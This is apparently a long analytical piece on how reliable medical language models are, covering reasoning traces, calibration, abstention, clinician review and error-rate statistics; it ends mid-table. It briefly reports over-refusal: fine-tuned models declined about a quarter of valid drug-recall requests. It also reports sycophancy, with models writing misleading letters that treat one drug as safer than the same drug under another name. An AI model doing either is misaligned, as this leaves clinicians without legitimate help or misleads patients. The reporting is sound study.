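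Step-by-step prompts seem to reduce hallucinations on Med-HALT, a set of medical tasks meant to provoke them, for instance with nonsensical questions or multiple-choice questions that have no correct option. Adding "Let's think step by step" significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons across 11 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

This is nearly the opposite of Wu and colleagues' 86.3%, but the two results are compatible. To reject a false premise or a set of wrong options, a model has to compare several statements with information from its training, and reasoning in writing helps it do so. Copying a diagnosis out of a discharge letter requires no such comparison. The two measures also apply to different text. Written steps can make the final answer more accurate and still contain false statements, as the traces that o3 judged did.

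### Reasoning that runs out or goes on too long

Reasoning can help a model only if the model finishes it. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 31B for maternal and child health and tested it on 217 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair were similar but had different diagnoses, and the model got credit only if it diagnosed both correctly.

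The model got 53.5% of the pairs right when it answered directly, but only 45.2% when it could reason for up to 3,000 tokens. With reasoning, it failed to return a usable answer in 94 of the 434 cases, and in 92 of those it had reached the token limit. When the researchers closed the unfinished reasoning and asked for the answer, the score rose to 63.6%. The same reasoning therefore scored about eight points below direct answers or ten points above them, depending on how the software handled the cut-off. Doctors would normally have no say in this, because whoever builds the product sets the limit.

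In 75 of the 94 unfinished traces, the model had already stated a diagnosis, and in 67 of those it gave the same one when asked to finish. In one case it wrote "Let's stick with vasa previa" (a condition in which fetal blood vessels lie across the cervix) and then kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. A simple program that searched for such phrases, without generating new text, recovered 30 of the 40 pairs that the extra step had rescued.

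The extra step could also change the answer. In one case it correctly changed the diagnosis from juvenile arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. In another, the trace's final diagnosis was postpartum haemorrhage due to coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, but the final answer was only "postpartum hemorrhage". The omission matters because a woman whose blood isn't clotting may need clotting factors as well as the usual treatment for bleeding.

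Written reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer before it reaches any limit. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a small version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Accuracy fell from 47.6% when the model answered directly to 41.9% when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong. In one question about organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly identified the poison and the role of atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

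Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to build up. However, they limited each reply to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and counted any reply without a readable answer as wrong. Given Adewuyi and colleagues' result, some of the 750 spoiled answers were probably cut off. The model did better still, at 51.8%, when it wrote nothing and the researchers took the option letter with the highest probability as its answer. This suggests that some of its errors came from producing a written answer rather than from gaps in its knowledge.

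### Where written reasoning helps and where it doesn't

Written reasoning helps most on tasks that require calculation. In *WearableQA* (2026), models answered questions about data from wearable health sensors. Writing out steps raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by up to 27 points on questions about a single signal and up to 14 on questions that combined several. Open models gained only two or three points on average, so the benefit also depends on how good the steps are.

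*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports the same division outside medicine. Models trained to reason did better on four of six tests, either because they made fewer mistakes or recovered from more of them. Ordinary models did better on a test that mainly rewarded recognising patterns.

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that prompting general-purpose, medical and commercial models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on questions about medical scans. On one set of questions, InternVL3-8B scored 74.0% with direct answers and 68.7% with steps. When the researchers marked the relevant region and added an expert's description of it, the scores were 85.1% and 85.3%. The steps did no harm once the model had a reliable description, so the earlier drop seems to have come from reasoning at length from a misread image. One of the four models in that experiment, Hulu-Med-7B,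 still scored about ten points lower with steps when given the same help.

Diagnosis over time is the most worrying exception, because it most resembles ward work. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split 1,050 published cases into single findings and revealed them to a model one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other AI models had marked the point where the evidence became sufficient.

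With reasoning switched on, all seven models that Feng and colleagues tested answered too early in at least 94% of cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 24.6% without reasoning to 97.3% with it, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy fell in six of the seven models. The exception was the smallest model, which almost always answered too early even without reasoning.

The comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of the models without reasoning, because Feng and colleagues counted only the cases in which a model committed to a diagnosis, and some models often never did. The fall in accuracy is still too large to ignore. The models had the necessary knowledge, since without reasoning they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86% once the evidence was sufficient. One possible explanation resembles what doctors call premature closure. A model asked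 to reason about two or three findings may argue for a particular diagnosis, and the argument then makes that diagnosis seem likely enough to commit to.

A hospital therefore has good reason to let a model reason when the model adjusts doses, answers a hard question with all the facts supplied, or has to detect that none of the obvious answers fits. The hospital has much less reason to ask for written steps when the model extracts facts from notes, although built-in reasoning helped the Qwen3 models with that task too. For scans, and for patients whose results are still coming in, the hospital would need to test the particular model with and without reasoning.

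### Better answers that nobody has to read

In the earlier formula for errors that get through, $e \times (1 - r \times d)$, better reasoning lowers the error rate $e$. It does not by itself change $r$, the share of wrong answers whose traces a clinician reads, or $d$, the chance that the reader spots the error. Adewuyi and colleagues' model got 123 of 434 cases wrong when it answered directly and 95 wrong when it could finish reasoning, which is 28 fewer errors without anyone reading the traces.

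If a clinician then read all 434 traces and caught errors at the rate at which junior clinicians found hallucinations (15.8%), that would remove about 15 more errors. This estimate is also rough, but it separates the benefit of the model reasoning in writing from the benefit of a clinician reading that reasoning. The patient gets the first benefit even if the developer hides the trace completely. The second takes hours of reading and has to be demonstrated in a trial with readers.

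Models seem to depend most on their written reasoning for problems they could not solve without it, so reading that reasoning may be most informative on the tasks where it improves answers most. This is a reason to test review of the reasoning on those tasks, but review might not help even there, since the reader still has to find the wrong step.

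## Confidence, abstention and how few errors would be enough

Premise 4 is that developers can make answers reliable and prove it. Testing this requires a numerical definition of "reliable". For a named task, such as finding pneumonia in radiology reports, a hospital would need to know how often the model is wrong and whether it is less confident in the answers that are most likely to be wrong. The hospital would also need to know how many errors remain after the doubtful cases go to a person, and decide how many it will accept.

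### What a confidence of 90% should mean

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into $B$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculate

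$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of those that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 40 answers at 65% confidence, of which 30 (75%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the model's confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. Overconfidence and underconfidence both count.

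*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) points out that accurate models can be poorly calibrated, especially on data unlike their training data. A low ECE isn't enough, because the confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a clinician decide which answers to doubt.

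If the model's confidence is reliable, the model can use *abstention*, declining to answer or passing the case to a person when it is too uncertain. Two figures describe the result: coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and its accuracy on those questions. Neither means much alone, because almost any model can reach 99% accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one way to choose the cut-off. The hospital sets a maximum error rate for accepted answers and collects a set of cases with known answers. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the error rate among the answers that would be accepted, then adds a margin for chance. It picks the cut-off that accepts the most answers while this total stays below the maximum. The method's guarantee on the error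 rate holds only as long as future patients resemble those in the set.

### Four models that write no reasoning

In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested models built to supply usable probabilities. A System 1 model receives text, images or both, and a question whose possible answers are fixed in advance. It returns a probability for each answer in a single pass, without generating text. The name comes from psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

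These models produce no reasoning trace, so users see only the answer and its probability. This is a harder test than the one in premise 4, where a model may reason before it answers.

The four models were TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.14, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and Cloudflare's Clef and Clef-flash, which anyone can download. Yang and colleagues ran them on 179,111 cases from 86 public tasks, covering 14 clinical domains and 20 languages. The models got a one-sentence description of the input, with no examples and no training on the task.

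The main measure was the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no question, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Type of task | Example | Average AUROC of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Licensing exam questions | 0.94 |
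| Text understanding | Findings stated in a radiology report | 0.93 |
| Clinical judgement from text | Emergency triage | 0.83 |
| Image perception | Type of scan, part of the body | 0.89 |
| Findings on two-dimensional images | Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | 0.84 |
| Findings on CT or MRI volumes | Pulmonary embolism | 0.69 |

These averages slightly overstate the models' performance, because they use whichever of the four did best on each task. A hospital has to choose a model before it knows the results. Jev was the best on 45 of the 78 main tasks, so a hospital that chose Jev would not have had the best model for the other 33.

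The median ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.07 on text tasks, depending on the model, and from 0.11 to 0.17 on imaging tasks. On text tasks, the probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones well. When Yang and colleagues withheld the less confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 0.76–0.83 to 0.96–0.99. On imaging tasks, it rose from 0.66–0.70 to 0.79–0.91, so roughly one to two of every ten remaining answers were still wrong.

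### A thousand reports, with and without abstention

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 reports through a model that is right 80% of the time, near the middle of the range for text. If staff accept every answer, 200 are wrong. If the model keeps only the more confident 500 and is right on 98% of them, 10 are wrong. (Across the ranges that Yang and colleagues report, the figures are 170 to 240 errors without abstention and 5 to 20 with it.)

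The other 190 errors are among the 500 answers that the model withheld, and a clinician now has to read those reports. If clinicians misread 4% of reports, whether easy or hard, they make 20 errors on these 500, which brings the total to 30 with the model's 10. They would have made 40 if they had read all 1,000, so in this case the hospital halves the reading and has fewer errors.

But the reports that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. Suppose that all 40 of the clinicians' errors would have been on the withheld reports. The clinicians still make those 40 errors and the model adds 10, for a total of 50. The hospital saves 500 readings but has 10 more errors. The outcome depends on whether the same reports are hard for both the model and the clinicians, which can't be determined from the model's own test scores.

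The 80% is an average over all kinds of text task, including exam questions and triage, so it is too low for the easiest reports. The best model had an AUROC of 1.00 for findings stated in chest X-ray reports. The average is about right for harder reading, such as working out the stage of a lung cancer from a CT report, where the best model's accuracy was 0.78.

The example also assumes that clinicians read a withheld report as carefully as any other. But *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. *OmniMed-Jev* concludes that handing a case over moves the error elsewhere without removing it. A hospital might avoid the problem by returning withheld reports to the ordinary queue unlabelled, but it would have to test whether that works.

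Models also have to abstain on the right cases. The same paper cites evidence that they rarely abstain when it matters clinically, and that their confidence can be badly miscalibrated for under-represented conditions even when the overall expected calibration error (ECE) is small. A hospital that sees 990 common cases and 10 rare ones could measure a very low ECE even if the model is confidently wrong about all 10.

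*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that when a model gives a wrong but definite answer, the software has no signal to send the case to a physician. The paper adds that counting how often a model abstains does not show whether abstention works. Researchers would need to show that errors are more common among the withheld cases, and that patients benefit when a physician reviews them.

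### Triage, scans and Yoruba

Yang and colleagues' models had one of their worst results in emergency triage. Nurses assigned the correct one of five urgency levels 85% of the time, while the best model did so 56% of the time. The AUROC for the same task was 0.82, so the models could roughly tell urgent patients from less urgent ones, but they often chose the wrong level, which a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would miss. Models also did worse than a simple points-based rule at classifying genetic variants, with an accuracy of 0.73 against the rule's 0.95.

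On CT and MRI, four of the nine tasks stayed below an AUROC of 0.60. The best model scored 0.54 for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, barely better than guessing. For prostate cancer on MRI, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.86 for radiologists. The method may partly explain these low scores. The software accepts at most four images per request, so the researchers sent each scan as separate slices 3 to 10 mm apart, and a small clot can lie between two slices. The best model reached 0.90 for bleeds inside the skull, which are often larger.

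Accuracy on the same 1,089 exam questions was also 2 to 7 percentage points lower in German than in English, and 20 to 39 points lower in Yoruba, a West African language. Clef-flash fell from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba. A cut-off that a developer sets on English questions therefore can't be used to predict how the model performs for a clinician who writes in Yoruba.

Skipping the reasoning also reduced accuracy. Yang and colleagues gave 32 of the tasks to generative models from the same families, which could reason before answering. The generative versions scored 3 to 5 points higher on *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer so that common answers don't dominate. On the five tasks that required clinical judgement, the generative versions of Clef and Clef-flash were ahead by 11 and 15 points. The generative versions were also 11 to 76 times slower.

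When the researchers instead read the two generative models' probabilities directly, without letting them reason first, they found no clear difference in accuracy from Clef and Clef-flash. The gap therefore probably comes from the reasoning rather than another difference between the models. This also fits the earlier comparisons, where written reasoning helped most when a model had to combine several facts.

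Yang and colleagues conclude that System 1 models are ready for use on predefined decisions about text, especially extracting information. Their results support this for the narrower tasks, but the models may have been trained on public test data, which would raise their scores, particularly on text. The researchers did not test the models in a hospital or measure patient outcomes.

### Well calibrated on exams, overconfident on patients

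A good calibration result on one task may not hold on another. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, gave an earlier version of Jev 172 questions from Spanish specialist-training exams and kept only the answers with a probability of at least 0.90. About three-quarters of the answers met that threshold, and 98.5% of those were right. They then gave it descriptions of patients, mostly with rare rheumatic diseases, and between 5 and 18 possible diagnoses to choose from. In the 52 cases where the list included the right diagnosis, only 13 of Jev's answers had a probability of at least 0.90, and 11 of those (84.6%) were right.

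Thirteen answers are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but Jev was also overconfident across the whole set, with an average probability of 66% and an accuracy of 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did better, getting 21 of 22 answers right at the same cut-off. A doctor who had learned from the exam results to trust Jev's "90%" would have been wrong to trust it as much with these patients.

Madrid-García and colleagues also compared the System 1 models with GPT-6 Sol, a generative model that stated its probabilities in text. GPT-6 Sol got 40 of the 52 cases right, more than any System 1 model, and no System 1 model had a practical advantage over it in calibration, so developers may not need a special kind of model to get trustworthy confidence estimates.

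Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found an even larger gap in calibration between exams and patients. Their model, which runs on a laptop, had an ECE of at most 0.063 on exam questions and published diagnostic puzzles. They then used it to estimate, from hospital records 24 hours after admission, whether each patient would die in hospital. It ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, slightly better than a conventional model trained on that hospital's data. But its ECE was 0.286, meaning its estimates were off by nearly 29 percentage points on average, because it had no information about how often patients in that hospital die.

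Lee and colleagues remedied this with a two-number correction, fitted to between 50 and 200 patients with known outcomes. It changed the probabilities but not the ranking, and the ECE fell to 0.007. This helps premise 4, since almost any hospital could collect 200 labelled cases. But the developer can't complete the demonstration alone, because the model's "30%" has no fixed meaning until someone checks it against local patients.

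Sometimes the ranking is poor too, and no such correction can help. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 668,331 notes from NYU Langone Health in New York to test how well models predict five outcomes: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, a long stay, a heavy burden of chronic illness and refusal of an insurance claim. Without training on these tasks, GPT-4o had an average AUROC of 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The best untrained model, DeepSeek-R1, did well only on deaths, at 94.2%, and scored between 60.4% and 71.1% on the other four tasks. The researchers suspect that published medical writing describes the warning signs of death well, but not the reasons insurers refuse claims.

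Jiang and colleagues also built their own model, Lang1, partly from the hospital's notes. Before they trained it on the five tasks, its predictions stayed close to or below chance, however many notes it had processed. After that training, a one-billion-parameter version averaged 85.2%, ahead of models up to 671 times its size. The GPT-4o figure is somewhat rough because the researchers could not see that model's probabilities and estimated them by asking each question ten times. The overall result still counts against buying one general model and relying on it for everything.

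Jiang and colleagues' paper weakens the argument for zero-shot reliability less than it seems to. In the paper, "zero-shot" means that the model had no training on the task, which the argument does not require. A hospital can train a model on its own notes and still rely on the answers without reviewing the reasoning, as long as it uses the model only for predictions it has tested.

### The errors that get past the clinician

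However good its confidence, a model will make some errors, and a hospital may hope that its clinicians catch them. If the model's error rate is $e$, and a clinician checks every answer by whatever means and catches a share $d$ of the errors, the earlier formula for the errors that get through reduces to

$$e(1 - d)$$

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and clinicians catch 15.8% of its errors, the share of hallucinations that junior clinicians caught in the *npj Digital Medicine* study, the error rate after review would be 4.2% (0.05 × 0.842). To get it down to 1%, clinicians would have to catch 80% of the errors. If they still caught only 15.8%, the developer would have to reduce the model's own error rate to about 1.2%.

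The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, who declined to follow about 70% of wrong diagnoses, would bring the same 5% error rate down to 1.5%. With them checking, a model error rate of 3.3% would be low enough to reach 1%. So the error rate a hospital can tolerate depends heavily on who checks the model's answers, and a product that is safe with specialists may not be safe with trainees.

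The formula assumes that clinicians reject wrong answers at the same rate as they find hallucinations, and that a clinician who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. It also assumes that $d$ doesn't change as the model improves, though it might. Finally, it counts a misspelled drug name and a fatal dose as one error each.

The most important assumption is that clinicians never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do this to a share $f$ of the right answers, the error rate becomes

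$$e(1 - d) + (1 - e)f$$

With $e$ at 5% and $d$ at 15.8%, checking removes 0.79 percentage points of error. If the clinicians also spoil one right answer in a hundred, they add 0.95 points, and patients would be better off without the check. With $d$ at 70%, checking helps as long as clinicians spoil fewer than about 3.7% of the right answers. The radiologists in Spitzer's study departed from the model's right diagnosis in 6% to 9% of cases when they saw its steps. However, that model was wrong in one case out of five, so it warranted more suspicion than one that is wrong in one out of twenty. As models improve, clinicians have to overrule them less often for checking to remain useful.

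People can do much better when they can see the original evidence. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans with radiologists who could see the AI's results. The services were imaging programs, not language models. The AI alone missed 45 bleeds (4.09%), and the radiologists missed 12 (1.09%). If those 12 were among the 45, the radiologists caught 73% of the AI's misses. They also raised only 4 false alarms, compared with 293 for the AI. Like Spitzer's radiologists, they could check each result against the scan.

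### What 3,000 cases without a serious error can show

A developer may report that its model handled 3,000 cases without a single serious error. That doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

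$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is very close when $p$ is small. The result is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation had no complications, and said it is valid for more than 30 patients.

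If a test of 3,000 cases finds no serious errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. A hospital group that asks the model 1,000 questions a day could still see one serious error a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious error. A single serious error in the 3,000 cases would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%.

In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Luna gave 127 answers to the English exam questions with a probability of at least 0.90, and all were right. By the same arithmetic, a test this small is still compatible with an error rate of up to 2.4%.

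The rule also applies only if someone would have noticed each serious error, the tested cases resemble future ones and the model stays the same. After an unannounced update, the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform. Tests that use well-formed questions also miss errors caused by faulty questions.

### Warning lights for doctors

A hospital could show doctors how doubtful an answer is and leave the decision to them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial of this. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, and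 saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour was based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the similar trial by Qazi and colleagues, errors in the advice lowered physicians' scores on a similar measure by 11.6 points, so a gain of this size would offset much of that loss. But the two trials used different models and physicians, and the true gain could be little more than one point.

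The physicians got the traffic light and the general warning together, so the trial can't show which mattered more. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a doctor would meet in practice. If only one in 20 were wrong, even a fairly good light would turn red for many right answers, and doctors might start to ignore it. The light also depends on three other models detecting the error, so it will stay green when they all make the same one.

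The result still gives some support to the argument against trace review. These physicians did better when they were shown a colour, which takes a second to read, and nobody asked them to read a reasoning trace.

### Colour-coded alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual arrangement by having a language model check the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o reads it in the background and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still reject the advice. Penda chose a fast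 model over the advantages of a reasoning model because it found that feedback had to arrive while the clinician was still deciding.

Michigan Public (2026) describes one such visit. Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own, heard a whoosh when she listened to an infant's heart. She credits the tool with making sure she followed it up, and says that on any other day the child would have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

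The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, and independent physicians, who did not know which visits had used it, rated a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The absolute figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. At that rate, a 16% reduction prevents a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18.

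Those rates depend on what the raters counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The alert's colour helped predict errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not in the choice of tests. The raters found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1%, 54.0% and 33.6%. Since about one "green" diagnosis in five was still wrong by the raters' standard, a hospital that let its staff skip further thought after a green tick would leave many errors in place.

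Clinicians also had to act on the alerts. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and the rate was almost as high for clinicians with the tool as for those without it. After Penda improved the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, the rate fell to 20%.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, which tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower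 with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers estimate that the true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

So fewer errors in the records did not clearly benefit patients. Any benefit would be hard to detect, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues also let clinicians decide whether to use the advice, without further incentives. Reviewers of the records were still more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

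An expert panel then reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% plainly unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged that 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The physicians in Qazi's trial trusted bad advice too much, whereas these clinicians often seem to have disregarded good advice. Both are failures to tell good answers from bad ones, and telling people to be more sceptical would help only with the first.

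Before the 2025 study, Penda audited an earlier version of the tool in 100 visits and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, that audit could not rule out a rate of unsafe advice of up to 3%. When the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the later version, it found 11 that were plainly unsafe. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious harm to the tool, but they warn that their trial could not detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

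### Perfection, the average doctor or the team

How few errors would be enough depends on what a hospital compares the model with. No doctor meets the simplest standard, perfection, and no finite test could show that a model had met it. If clinicians now harm patients through errors that a model would avoid, then refusing to use the model until it is perfect also harms patients.

A more natural standard is the error rate of the clinicians who do the work now, though many clinicians want AI to do better than that. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered ophthalmology, dermatology, radiology and radiation oncology, 64.1% of respondents thought an AI screening tool should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so for a tool that supports diagnosis. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes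 an informal poll of 44 staff in a Danish radiology department about reading X-rays for knee arthritis. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of reports by people but only 6.8% of those by AI.

There are good reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a doctor. A model's blind spot affects patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. A doctor who is unsure can also ask a colleague, while a model may give a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. But a standard based on human performance depends heavily on which clinicians the model is compared with. By the raters' count, a tool that got 25% of diagnoses wrong would be an improvement in Penda's clinics, though few hospitals with specialists on call would accept it.

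The third possibility is to judge the doctor and the model together, since the patient receives their combined result. In the skull CT study, the team did far better than the AI alone, but Spitzer and colleagues found that their model alone outscored every group of radiologists. A hospital can find out which result it will get only by testing the team, as Agweyu and colleagues did in their trial.

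The weakness of the team standard is that it depends on doctors continuing to check as carefully as they did in the trial. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and attentive doctors catch 80% of the errors, the team's error rate is 1%, which looks excellent. If the doctors come to trust the product and stop checking, the share of errors they catch, $d$, falls to zero and the error rate returns to 5%, even though the model hasn't changed. People argue for zero-shot reliability because they expect this to happen. For answers that clinicians will in practice accept unread, they are right to insist on the model's own error rate, measured on the questions it chooses to answer.

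A hospital could compare the model with its own pharmacists at adjusting doses to kidney function for the same patients. If the pharmacists get 1% of doses wrong, the model would need to give at least 300 answers without an error, not counting abstentions, before the hospital could conclude that it was no worse. Dangerous overdoses might have to stay below one in 1,000, and showing that would take at least 3,000 answers without one. The hospital would have to start counting again whenever the supplier changed the model.

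## Reliability when the question is flawed or worded differently

A hospital that tests a model on 3,000 well-written dosing questions still won't know how the model handles the questions its staff type. In the kidney example, the doctor gave the patient's age, weight and creatinine. Suppose a colleague forgets the weight and asks whether a woman of 80 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL needs the reduced dose. Her clearance is 28.3 mL/min if she weighs 60 kg, which means she needs it, but 33.1 if she weighs 70 kg, which means she doesn't. A reliable model would ask for the weight or explain that the answer changes at about 63.5 kg. A model that assumes a typical weight and answers "No" may be making a mistake that tests with complete questions would not reveal.

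Such mistakes can easily outnumber the ones that ordinary tests measure. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of well-formed questions and 50% of flawed ones, and one question in 20 is flawed. Its overall error rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 3.45\%$$

and nearly three-quarters of its errors come from the flawed questions. These figures are invented, but Gu and colleagues (2025) warn that high test scores may hide how badly models cope with incomplete or ambiguous input, which is common in real care. Zero-shot reliability has to cover such questions too, along with those that contain typing errors or false beliefs.

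### Two names for one drug

A model shows *sycophancy* when it goes along with a user's mistaken belief despite having the knowledge to correct it. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who asks a model why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. They are the same drug, so the only correct reply is that neither is safer, but a sycophantic model invents a reason why acetaminophen is.

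The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on 50 drugs, from very common to fairly rare. They had already shown that these models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. In the test prompt, they claimed that a brand-name drug had new side effects and asked for a persuasive letter telling people to take the generic version instead.

All three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. The smaller Llama model wrote it for 47, and the larger one refused 21 times.

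Chen and colleagues then added permission to refuse to the prompt, and GPT-4 refused 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When they also added a reminder to recall how the brand and generic names were related, each model refused 47 (94%) and correctly explained that the two names referred to the same drug. With both additions, GPT-4o-mini refused only 31 requests. The smaller Llama model also refused more often, but usually without giving the right reason.

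So GPT-4 and GPT-4o already had the knowledge they needed, but they applied it only when given a prompt that no ordinary user would write. Patients wouldn't write it because anyone who knew enough to add "first check whether these are the same drug" would have little need to ask the question.

Training worked better than prompting for the smaller models. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini further (fine-tuning) on 300 illogical requests paired with good refusals. They then tested it, without any hints, on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set. It refused all 100, up from 12 before training, and gave the correct reason for 79.

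But a model that refuses everything would also refuse all 100, so Chen and colleagues also tried 20 valid requests, including some based on real drug recalls. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and the fine-tuned Llama model with 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance, because the models explained their refusals and did about as well as before on general tests. That seems generous, because a hospital pharmacist who needs to send out a recall notice can't use a model that refuses a quarter of the time. With only 20 requests, GPT-4o-mini's true rate of wrongful refusal could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

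The 50-out-of-50 result also calls for caution. A model may treat a request for a letter as a writing exercise and still correct a patient who asks a plain question. The request also has some logic, since a brand and its generic can contain different inactive ingredients, or one manufacturer's batch can be contaminated. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Chen and colleagues expected models that reason before answering to do better, so the 100% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

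### Asking "are you sure?"

A doctor who doubts an answer may say so and see whether the model changes its answer. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such doubt, using 897 published cases that required a diagnosis and 1,000 research questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". After each answer, the user objected four times. The first objection expressed mild confusion, the second repeated a misconception, the third offered a personal anecdote and the fourth questioned whether an AI could be trusted.

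The table shows how often four of the models had kept their original answer throughout.

| Model | Diagnosis, after one objection | Diagnosis, after four | Yes/no/maybe, after four |
|---|---|---|---|
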